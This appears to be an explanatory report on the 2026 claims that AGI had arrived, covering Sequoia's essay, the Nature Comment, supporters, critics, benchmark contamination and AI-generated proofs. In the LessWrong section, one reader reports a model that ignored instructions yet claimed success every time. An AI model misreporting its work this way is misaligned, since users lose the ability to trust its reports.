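In Britain, Lewis Liu responded to the essay within days in the London business newspaper City AM. *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence* reported that the essay had "dominated conversations across the AI builder community for days". Liu is an AI scientist, company founder and venture investor, so his report is better evidence of the essay's reach within the industry than of its reach among the wider public. He sent the essay to his own co-founders because he thought its distinction between talking and doing would push them to be more ambitious. But he thought that calling today's agents AGI would damage AI's credibility and its safe use, partly because ChatGPT had insisted to him that a real diplomatic crisis over Greenland was not happening. He proposed the term "Artificial Narrow Intelligence"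 instead.

### Sequoia's stake in its examples

Some of this early coverage mentioned that Sequoia had money at stake. Liu called the firm "a major OpenAI investor", and JLW Newsletter pointed out that Sequoia was announcing the arrival of a technology it had been "betting billions on". TBPN Digest described Ricursive, a chip design start-up that Huang cited, as "Sequoia-backed". But none of the three said how many of the essay's other examples were also Sequoia investments.

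Grady and Huang called themselves investors but disclosed no stake in the companies they named. Their list of products that function as professionals includes eight specialist start-ups, and Sequoia appears to have invested in all of them. Six appear on Sequoia Capital's own page of investment news, *Funding announcement*. Sequoia partner Luciana Lixandru named Harvey among the firm's investments at a London conference, according to Newcomer's *CVAI London*. The evidence for Harmonic is weaker because it comes from an outside directory, Startups Gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Sequoia*.

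| Start-up | What its product functions as, according to the essay | Evidence that Sequoia invested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Medical specialist | Sequoia Capital, announcement by Pat Grady |
| Harvey | Law firm associate | Newcomer, citing Luciana Lixandru |
| XBOW | Security tester | Sequoia Capital, announcement by Konstantine Buhler and Lauren Reeder |
| Traversal | Engineer who keeps online services running | Sequoia Capital, announcement by Bogomil Balkansky and Charlie Curnin |
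| Day AI | Sales and revenue staff | Sequoia Capital, announcement by Dannie Herzberg |
| Juicebox | Recruiter | Sequoia Capital, announcement by David Cahn and three colleagues |
| Harmonic | Mathematician | Startups Gallery |
| Ricursive | Chip designers | Sequoia Capital, announcement by Stephanie Zhan |

Grady was personally involved in one of these investments, OpenEvidence. He wrote the announcement about the company and hosted a podcast episode about it. Sequoia's partnership with OpenEvidence dates from 2024, according to *Daniel Nadler*, Sequoia Capital's profile page for the company's founder.

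The essay's last example is that GPT-5.2 and Claude function as AI researchers. Newcomer reports that Sequoia has also backed the companies that make them, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agent in the recruiting story looks through the staff of companies including LangChain, and Huang wrote a Sequoia funding announcement for that company too.

Grady and Huang naturally drew their examples from companies Sequoia had invested in, which they knew best. But Sequoia profits if customers believe that Harvey can do an associate's work. Founders reading Sequoia's website could probably guess that it had invested in these companies, but people who read the examples in a newspaper column or newsletter were less likely to know.

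Liu quoted Sequoia as saying that the legal AI companies Harvey and Legora both "function as associates", and said these were the firm's exact words. The essay on Sequoia's website names only Harvey, so either the firm later changed the line or Liu misquoted it.

### From the university to the philosophy blogs

The university's account of the Comment was fairly cautious. Johnson wrote that "four experts" believed AGI had arrived, called their conclusion controversial and made clear that the article was a Comment. The one exception was the sentence "Seventy-five years later, that future is here," which followed a description of Turing's 1950 test and did not attribute the view to anyone.

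Johnson also reported GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test before setting out the academics' reasoning. Chen and colleagues had opened their article similarly, with Turing, the 73% result and a finding that readers preferred literary texts written by LLMs to those by human experts. This helps explain why some reports put the Turing test at the centre of the argument. The AI news site Creati.ai went furthest, stating in *UC San Diego Faculty Declare AGI Has Arrived in Nature Comment* (2026) that recent models, "specifically OpenAI's GPT-4.5", had met Turing's criteria for general intelligence. By then GPT-4.5 was about a year old, and the Comment's claim was about leading LLMs in general.

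Mindplex repeated the title and subtitle of the university's press release. It wrote that the university was highlighting "the collaborative nature of this consensus", which was a consensus among four colleagues who had written an article together.

The philosophy blogs were more precise about who was making the claim. Daily Nous reported that "a group of researchers, including two philosophers" were making an argument, then named all four and their departments. Leiter Reports named the two philosophers, described the other two by field and asked, "What do informed readers think?" The first two replies were simply yes and no, and the blog's host then said he would post only comments with arguments. The thread grew to 51 responses. *Turing cycles* (2026), another philosophy blog post, also named the four and said that they "argue that current AI has general intelligence".

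Some people in these discussions had not read the whole Comment. One reader on Daily Nous had no access to it, and others said they had only skimmed it or were reacting to the quoted passages. Chen gave Leiter a view-only link to share. Some of the people who complained that the academics had argued too briefly had therefore seen only part of the argument, though others who made the same complaint quoted the Comment at length.

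### Four academics or *Nature*?

The philosopher Martin Peterson, who was sympathetic to the conclusion of the Nature piece, wrote on Daily Nous, "We should remember that it's a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper." Many people who passed on the news didn't make this distinction, and some attributed the claim to the journal itself.

A Chinese-language Yahoo News story of 4 February did both. The University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧* preserves the headline, which announces a "stunning declaration" by *Nature* that the Turing test no longer works and that AI's expert-level intelligence surpasses humans. The accompanying text credits philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists, but calls their article a 論文, the usual word for an academic paper. It also says that they "pointed out" that AGI exists, which presents the claim as fact.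 The headline was also wrong about AI surpassing humans, which the academics had not claimed.

The story is in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in mainland China, so it is poor evidence of how mainland readers heard the news. The glossary's English example comes from a May *South China Morning Post* report on the Chinese technology company Alibaba. That report describes AGI as still under development.

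In Germany, the commentator Lars Fischer correctly attributed the claim that AGI already exists to four researchers. According to a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, he judged that they were right but had made it too easy for themselves. One German commentary and one British column are too little evidence of a national response in either country. English-language writers also misattributed the claim, so the error does not follow national lines.

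Alberto Romero attributed the claim to both the journal and the researchers in one issue of his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Romero (2026), in *Weekly Top Picks #113*, put "Nature: AGI is here" in the subtitle and "Nature says AGI is already here" in the summary, but in the body he wrote that "four researchers" had argued for it, and gave their fields. He evidently knew who had made the claim, and the journal's name was shorter and more striking.

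The Comment's title probably made the mistake easier to make. It ends with "The evidence is clear", which sounds like a finding, and readers saw it under the name of a journal best known for research.

Crediting Sequoia's essay to the firm was much safer than crediting the Comment to *Nature*. One of Sequoia's leaders co-wrote the essay, and the firm repeated the claim at its own event in April. *Nature* did nothing comparable for the Comment.

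The difference matters most when writers put the two declarations together, which few did. Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*, published on 6 February, is the clearest case. It took the pairing as a sign that elite opinion was converging on the view that AI works. The essay correctly calls the Nature article a Comment, but then says that "Nature is codifying AGI into the scientific consensus". If the Comment isn't treated as scientific consensus, the pairing shows only that two investors and four academics reached similar-sounding conclusions from different definitions. That similarity still has some value as evidence, since neither group seems to have relied on the other, but it doesn't show that a leading investment firm and the scientific establishment agree.

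### Large news organisations

Ground News, which groups reports of the same story from many outlets, listed only four articles with the Comment and named a philosophy blog, Daily Nous, as the outlet that broke the news. At least one of the four was unrelated, describing a writer's realisation that AI depends on physical infrastructure. The count is also incomplete, because the group left out the Yahoo story. Still, one might have expected a claim in one of the world's best-known journals that AGI had arrived to attract more attention.

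Larger publications did cover AGI in these months, but they concentrated on company executives. In *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, published in *The Atlantic* in February, Matteo Wong (2026) described how the heads of the leading AI companies had come to disagree about when AGI would arrive. Less than two years earlier, they had mostly expected it by the late 2020s. Now Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought that something like it might be running by the end of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it could take another decade, and Sam Altman said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by". "Now the consensus is gone," Wong wrote, in a passage excerpted in Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*. Within days of that article, Tree of Woe described a consensus that was forming. The two accounts are compatible because Wong was describing executives' forecasts, while Tree of Woe was describing whether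 people believed that AI was powerful.

In late March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that the remark "made headlines". The article contrasted it with recent research papers that said AGI had not arrived and proposed new ways to measure it.

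The same thing happened in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era", and three days later Jensen Huang declared again that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) links to *Business Insider* for Jensen Huang's statement and to an interview in the business newsletter Stratechery for Brockman's. It notes that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Grady and Huang of Sequoia had offered a loose definition in January, and Chen and colleagues had argued for theirs at length. So the better-explained claims seem to have received less coverage. One likely reason is the executives' positions, and in September journalists also had a new model to report on.

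In China, Wu Jiangfeng (2026) was more suspicious of the September claims. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), published on the business and technology site Huxiu, treated such announcements as a way to shape the expectations of investors and markets. Brockman's phrase presented a product release as a historic moment. Jensen Huang's statement, which mentioned the computing power Nvidia had contributed, implied that more computing power leads to leaps in intelligence, and Nvidia sells the chips that provide it. Most of the January coverage of Sequoia had not included this kind of analysis, even though the firm had a financial interest in nearly every product it named.

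## Commentators who agreed that AGI had arrived

The people who publicly agreed that AGI had arrived included a novelist, an engineering professor, a programmer alarmed about AI risk and the Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen. Some thought it was enough that the models could handle almost any subject. Others changed their minds after working with the new agents, and Andreessen cited the quality of the advice he was getting.

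### Generality

*AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, by the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), appeared on 4 January, ten days before Sequoia's declaration. Sloan wanted people to read the term plainly and thought its key word was "general". Earlier landmark systems each did one kind of thing. AlexNet labelled photographs, AlphaGo played Go and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. Language models were also trained on a narrow task, but that training equipped them for a huge range of others, which surprised even their builders.

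Sloan therefore dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3. He says GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained specifically for them. This overstates its results, since it beat the specialised models on some tasks and trailed them on others. But no single model had competed with specialised ones on so many tasks before, which is enough for Sloan's argument.

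As a test, Sloan imagines appearing in front of the paper's authors just after publication, with a laptop connected to the models of 2026. He has no doubt that they would say, "This is obviously AGI!" He then asks why so few people in the industry say it today. He suggests that they may be nervous because AGI should have changed more than it has, or that their reluctance may be strategic, since a goal that keeps receding always justifies a bit more money and electricity. If outsiders announce that the industry has succeeded, they can ask it what happens now. Sloan, who once worked at Twitter, thinks ordinary users have every right to do this, because Twitter's staff used the platform more than anybody and still failed to understand what other people did with it.

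The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the argument on his blog three days later. Some programmers who discussed the essay doubted the laptop test. They thought the GPT-3 researchers would see a better version of what they already had, which still invented facts and could not learn from use. Unlike a person, a model can use the lesson of an earlier mistake only if someone includes it in the input.

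Sloan concedes that the models have no access to the physical world and that they struggle with unfamiliar puzzles that people solve in minutes. He contrasts their "immediate generality" with the "eventual generality" of a diligent human. But he doesn't think such distinctions should delay the declaration, and proposes "Robin's Razor", which holds that if you are sorting generality into kinds, you are looking at AGI. The razor is funny, but it is a poor rule because Sequoia's whole definition depends on whether a system can keep going until it succeeds.

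On Daily Nous, the philosopher Martin Peterson called the *Nature* Comment "pretty good and convincing", though he did not say which of its arguments had convinced him. Most of the other comments there were critical. Another reader, David Duffy, explained his view by comparing the models' failings to neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He did not think that such deficits show a lack of general intelligence. His comparison is a good answer to the complaint about the hot stove, at least for anyone who thinks that a system can be intelligent without being able to hold a job.

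### Jagged ability

Karthik Duraisamy, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, used to argue that AGI was a distraction from making models useful. In *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, Duraisamy (2026) admitted he had been wrong. He wrote it within about a week of the *Nature* Comment. He thought the Comment laid out the arguments better than any other article he had read, though he did not ask readers to agree with all of it.

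Duraisamy calls what has arrived "AjoGI". The *j* stands for "jagged", a word the International AI Safety Report had also used for the models' uneven abilities. The *o* stands for "operational", because he considers what the models do and not how they do it. He accepts the Comment's point that nobody expects a physicist to match Einstein. But he agrees with Chen and colleagues only in part, because he reserves the term AGI for something he thinks is close but has not yet arrived.

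The speed of improvement impressed him most. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which took about four months, shocked him, and he now thinks the best models beat top PhD students on some tasks. He also thinks the term LLM, which the Comment uses throughout, is out of date. Commercial models now come with software that lets them run code, check their mathematics and try again, and many of the biggest gains come from that software. If he is right, the parrot objection is weaker, because a system that runs its own code and reads the error message gets information that was not in its training text.

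Calling AGI "jagged" also concedes a good deal to critics. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in R&D World, said that the models could solve complex mathematical problems while struggling with "some very dumb problems". Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, similarly describes AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He considers a definition under which you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and says that AI clearly does not meet it. Todd and Duraisamy hardly differ on the facts, but Duraisamy thinks AI's expert performances are enough to call it jagged AGI, while under a definition like the one Todd considers, the gaps mean it is not AGI.

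### A break with earlier tools

Others agreed because of their experience using the agents. The writer on Conffab, who has worked in technology for more than 40 years, would have called the models "power tools" until December 2025. Then, within four to six weeks, the writer had two of the three most astonishing moments of that career while working with Claude Code and other new agents. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) quotes a programmer who felt that "some powerful alien tool was handed around" the profession.

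There is no reason to doubt these first-hand reports, but they are mostly about software. The policy writer Dean Ball went further, holding that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less amounted to AGI, or at least passed the test in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was one of several people worried about AI risk who disputed this in January. Programmers may well see an agent do most of their job, but most economically valuable work is not programming.

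### The list from 2018

In late February a LessWrong user named Gordon posted *AGI is Here*, a little over two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. He asked himself what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2, and listed four abilities:

1. thinking, including novel reasoning
2. planning, including plans for actions that nobody has envisioned before
3. achieving goals, including instrumental goals that the system sets for itself
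4. enough flexibility to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do

Gordon thought it was hard to deny that the two models had the first three. When a reader complained that he had given no examples, he replied that people were using the same models and could judge for themselves.

The case is strongest for thinking. Chen and colleagues had already pointed to new mathematics, and more followed later in 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966. A mathematician who had worked on the problem for years said the proof departed from an approach that everyone in the field had taken since 1935.

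Gordon's evidence on planning came from code. He gives a model several hundred lines of standing instructions and a few hundred words describing what he wants, and it completes many software tasks in one go. If the objective is clear and measurable, it can keep working for hours or even days. Another reader was also impressed, but would have bet against Opus 4.6 being good enough outside code and mathematics.

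An instrumental goal is one that serves a further goal, as when Sequoia's recruiting agent decided to search for conference talks. Agents did set themselves such goals. They seldom chose the final goal, but the list does not require that. Gordon's own example was a "just-barely-functioning paperclip maximizer", named after a thought experiment about an AI that makes paper clips at the expense of everything else. One reader had a much more frustrating time getting a model to extract sections from books, as it ignored numbered instructions and claimed success every time. The reader suggested that what Gordon had mistaken for AGI was "an LLM plus a LW user piloting it patiently". The reader's model appears to have been Google's and not one of the two in the post, but the remark about piloting also fits Gordon's hundreds of lines of instructions.

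Gordon thought that only flexibility was open to real debate, because he could make a peanut butter sandwich and the models could not. He blamed their harnesses, the software around them, and was confident that with a few weeks and some advances in robotics the same models could do it, perhaps at great expense. Making a sandwich is harder than that suggests. In Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025), Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, explains that a robot skipping down a pavement interacts only with the ground, while a person picking up a bottle uses vision to correct the movement continuously. Todd also rejects the more general claim that only the surrounding software is missing. He thinks some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the software, nobody has AGI yet. Still, the list requires only a meaningful attempt at *most*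 tasks, and a system could manage that without making a sandwich.

Gordon called the result "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label. In the comments he said he was "freaking out" and had not been trying to make a rigorous argument. He hoped the post would push people to reduce the risk of catastrophe, for instance by coordinating a pause. Sloan had wanted the same declaration to counter talk of an imminent transformation. One reader warned Gordon that announcing AGI now might underwhelm people and lead them to ignore later warnings.

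### What people in the past would have said

Sloan, Gordon and the Conffab writer all appeal to the judgement of people in the past. The Conffab writer argues that anybody shown these agents in November 2022, including AI researchers, would have called them intelligent. This is a fair response to critics who raise the standard whenever a machine meets it.

But nobody can ask the people of 2018, and people who now reconstruct their old standards already know what the machines can do. Gordon wrote only that he would "probably have said something like this". Definitions written at the time are better evidence, and they are stricter. OpenAI, where the GPT-3 researchers worked, published its charter in 2018. An afternoon with Sloan's laptop could not have shown those researchers that the models met the charter's definition of AGI, though it would surely have amazed them.

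People can also have good reasons to change a standard. Chess once seemed to require something close to general intelligence, until computers mastered it and turned out to be good at nothing else. The research firm Forrester avoided relying on memory by writing down its criteria in August 2025. After the declarations of September 2026, it announced its verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

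### Founding a company

A reader who completely disagreed with *AGI is Here* replied by quoting the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who reserves "AGI" for systems that can autonomously do "the kinds of stuff that ambitious human adults can do". His examples are founding and running companies, research and development, learning new skills, and operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control after very little practice. He wrote that an LLM that tried to found a company and run it for years would "crash and burn".

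The items on Gordon's list are attempts, whereas Byrnes wants a system to succeed for years without human direction. A founder has to work out what the tasks are, wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and pick up knowledge that no training data could contain. METR estimated Opus 4.6's limit at about 12 hours of human work, or a day and a half of a founder's first year. Another reader of the post cited that limit and the models' inability to keep learning as the main reason the models were far from any threshold that mattered, such as being able to copy themselves to another server and earn enough to pay for their own computing.

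Byrnes has also used the example of an AI that builds a company with $1 billion in annual revenue without human intervention. He suggested that if people were like current AIs, they could do narrow parts of that work, but angels or some other intelligence would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks. Chapin Lenthall-Cleary called building such a company an "insane" standard because almost no human could meet it. Byrnes replied that the company was an example of what AI could not yet do and was never part of his definition. That is a reasonable answer, but most adults never found a company of any size, so Byrnes's case is stronger if it rests on things ordinary people do without supervision for decades, such as raising children.

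To meet his standard, an AI system would have to choose a business, find the money, hire people or other agents, notice when customers were leaving, and still be in business years later. The journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American about a similar attempt, his start-up staffed by AI agents, one of which, named Megan, tried to supervise a human intern. Even if the company had thrived, it would not have met the standard, because Ratliff founded it himself and decided that it should build an AI agent product, which he thought agents would know about.

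Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March that AGI had been achieved, but he was using a far easier test. According to R&D World, he imagined an agent whose app goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so by Byrnes's definition he was saying that AGI did not exist.

### Expert advice

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued on Joe Rogan's podcast in May that AGI had arrived. TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026) reports that he called the latest models "as smart as a person" and thought the industry had crossed the line about three months earlier. He said that 99% of the time, a model gave him a better answer than almost any expert he could consult. This is strong praise from a billionaire investor, who can consult very good experts. Models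 also cover medicine, law and programming at once, which no human adviser does. His firm's summary of the episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), describes AI as giving individuals capabilities that used to require teams of experts.

ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* noted that Andreessen cited neither a scientific definition nor a consensus. His dates were also imprecise, since two of the models he named, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out eleven weeks apart. Analytics Drift, writing about a similar post he made on X in April, pointed out that his firm had hundreds of millions of dollars invested in AI companies.

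A bigger problem is that Andreessen was grading answers in fields where he is not an expert. A fluent wrong answer about a medical symptom could easily impress him more than a doctor's hesitant right one. Even perfect advice would not meet Sequoia's standard, which requires AI to carry out tasks rather than just talk.

TechRadar observed that Sam Altman, whose company made one of the models on Andreessen's list, had not yet called it AGI. Andreessen's claim still spread well beyond the technology press. Andreessen expects AI's effects to be overwhelmingly positive, but in The Blaze's *Glenn Beck warns AGI is already here after Andreessen's bombshell*, Beck, a conservative broadcaster, treats the announcement as a reason to ask whether humanity is ready.

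## Critics who answered that test scores and working agents are not general intelligence

Other commentators did not accept the good answers that impressed Andreessen or the finished work that impressed Gordon as evidence of general intelligence. Three of them made that case in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter that *Nature* published as Correspondence within about two weeks of the Comment. They were Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome; Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour at the University of Milan-Bicocca; and Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim in 2023.

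Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded the letter in a preprint with the same title, and Marcus ran a long version in his newsletter. In that version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse people who announce AGI of "conflating increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations with intelligence itself". Capraro reduced the case to three points in a tweet, which a blogger summarised on 18 February 2026 in *AGI has NOT been achieved*. Capraro argued that people announcing AGI had changed the definition, confused benchmark scores with the ability to handle novelty, and ignored that the same output can come from very different processes. The long version adds that AI's economic effects are too small, and that the models lack persistent goals, long-horizon reasoning and reliability.

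### How fairly they describe the Comment

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that Chen's group treats "success on the Turing Test" as evidence of AGI. That is accurate but leaves out most of the argument, since Chen and colleagues use the Turing test only for the lowest of their three tiers. The critics also point out that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, fooled judges with conversational tricks. This is a good objection to the Turing test, but it does not apply to the olympiad medals or the scientific hypotheses that held up in experiments.

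The critics' account of the Comment is incomplete but not false, since the Comment does open with Turing and GPT-4.5's 73% score, and the critics answer its mathematical evidence separately. Still, someone who read only their reply would think the Comment much easier to refute than it is.

Chen and colleagues do not appear to have published a response. They had already addressed part of the criticism in their Comment, where they conceded that LLMs form no independent goals but denied that intelligence requires them.

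### Whether the definition has slipped

In the critics' account, AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Later writers weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or a large share of economically useful work, as commercial incentives grew. For the original meaning they rely mainly on a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter expressed this as a formula:

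Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, V is the total reward it can expect to earn in a given environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. An agent that does well in more environments is more intelligent by this measure, though nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

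This definition is an awkward choice for the critics. It sets no threshold for AGI, so it can be used to rank a model against a person but not to show that the model falls short of AGI. It also measures only what an agent achieves, not how, which is the approach the critics attack in the rest of their reply.

The economic meaning of AGI is also an early one, since Gubrud already had industrial and military work in mind in his 1997 paper. The critics could have made a stronger case from the definition that Legg, Goertzel and Voss popularised in the early 2000s, which required a system to learn tasks and do them reliably. The Comment's definition is looser because it mentions neither learning nor reliability, which were what the models of early 2026 were worst at.

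### Gaming the tests

A benchmark measures ability only if the model has not prepared for that test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks, or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. They cite work on medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that can answer a medical question without the necessary facts has probably learned something about the test instead.

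*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), published in October, gives a fuller account. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the leading models had scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

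Memorising solutions raises a model's score above its real ability, while some of the faulty tests lowered scores by rejecting code that worked. When SWE-bench Pro, a later test built to limit leaks, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder.

Landgrebe and Smith found similar problems elsewhere. When researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. (Landgrebe and Smith cite an unrelated paper for this.) A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting leaked test questions works consistently. Landgrebe and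 Smith infer that a high score is not necessarily due to contamination, but that one can rarely rule contamination out.

This is a good reason to distrust the benchmark tables that companies publish with each new model. It applies less to the Comment's best evidence, because Olympiad organisers set new problems every year and unsolved problems have no solutions to leak.

The critics also cite economic evidence that they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence: the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from it. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and both sources predate the models that the Comment and Sequoia's essay were about. Firms may also gain little from a capable tool because they have not yet reorganised their work around it. Chen and colleagues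 had also denied that profit is part of the definition of intelligence. The economic objection is stronger against Grady and Huang, who had asked founders to judge AI by what it gets done.

### The study of news ratings

The critics compare LLMs to pigeons in a 1964 experiment. The birds learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but few psychologists would credit them with flexible reasoning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, to show that LLMs also reach humanlike answers by other means.

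In the first part of the study, six LLMs used homepage text to judge whether 2,286 English-language news outlets were reliable. NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites, had rated 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% of them, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32%.

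Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. Much of its verdict therefore came from what it already associated with the outlet rather than from the page.

The second part compared a model with people. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking each assessed six Italian news sites. They chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the results could be compared for 27 outlets. Nearly all the participants and agents ranked factual accuracy first, but Gemini consistently put disclosure of ownership in its top three, while people often put it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional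 writing. Gemini also rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that people trusted.

The study does support the claim that people and models use different criteria, but the model judged better than the people did, at least on unreliable outlets. Gemini identified every unreliable outlet in the comparison, while people's judgments bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini's use of ownership as a criterion is also closer to what professional fact-checkers do.

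The critics' summary also goes beyond the published results. They write that human evaluators often withheld firm judgments or lowered their confidence when evidence was thin, while the models stayed confident. But participants had to answer yes or no when asked whether each site was reliable, and Loru and colleagues describe no such pattern in their article. They caution that their small sample limits how far the results generalise. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were older or smaller than those Chen and colleagues had in mind.

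An essay in Scientific American made the same argument to a wider audience. A person who reads a surprising headline considers the outlet's record and whether the story fits with other events. According to the essay, LLMs cannot take these steps, and when they reach the same answer as a person, it is for unrelated reasons.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci went further in another letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026). He argues that we do not need to invoke intelligence to explain what an LLM does, because its builders already know the mechanism, the statistical prediction of text, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for people. He allows that AGI is possible in principle, but wants evidence of behaviour that the mechanism cannot account for. It is hard to see what could meet this demand, since everything an LLM does comes from its mechanism, just as everything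 a person does comes from a brain. Knowing that a model predicts text also does not explain why it produces a valid proof rather than a plausible but wrong one.

### The proofs of 2026

By February, LLMs had solved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, replied that the results came mainly from searching and recombining known techniques very fast. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

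The second answer was the first to fail. GPT-5.5 Pro solved Erdős's unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this one of the central open problems of discrete geometry in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. But the models were still far from dependable at research mathematics. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in June got six or seven of ten new research-level problems right.

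On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is impractical. The conjecture is well known. Three computer scientists had rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

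Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband published her first reactions in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a checker find errors after reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and she called it "alien craziness". She said the code was built recursively and was neither of the two that specialists would have expected.

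She was much more critical of the writing, which she found impossible to read without help from AI. She also found irrelevant citations, and appeals to earlier work that did not explain how the paper got around known obstacles. At that point people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs. Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, had verified the Unique Games proof and some others.

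Inventing a new code for the purpose goes beyond what the critics meant by recombining known techniques. Even if the new construction has older parts, so does nearly every proof by a human mathematician. The release also included a matrix multiplication method that Aaronson described as completely different from earlier ones, and an answer to a question he had helped to pose in 2007. That answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

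In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026) chose the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to make fun of the objection that language models only parrot their training data, and then had to explain the joke to readers who took it literally.

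Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem concerns how much harder the permanent of a matrix is to compute than its determinant. Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix grows at least as fast as exp(*c* log^(4/3) *n*) for some constant *c*, while OpenAI's has the slightly weaker exponent 5/4. Both bounds outgrow every polynomial in *n*, so either is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP.

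In September, Aaronson (2026) complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about sceptics who shrug at each new feat and name another that would really impress them. The complaint is only partly fair to these three critics, who had said in advance that correct proofs would not change their minds and that robustness and reliability were what mattered. But their reason for discounting the proofs no longer holds.

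### Reliability

The critics' complaint about long-horizon reasoning was also soon out of date, since METR estimated that same month that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reliability is their strongest remaining point. In February they called the models "brittle", sensitive to the wording of a prompt and inconsistent outside curated tests.

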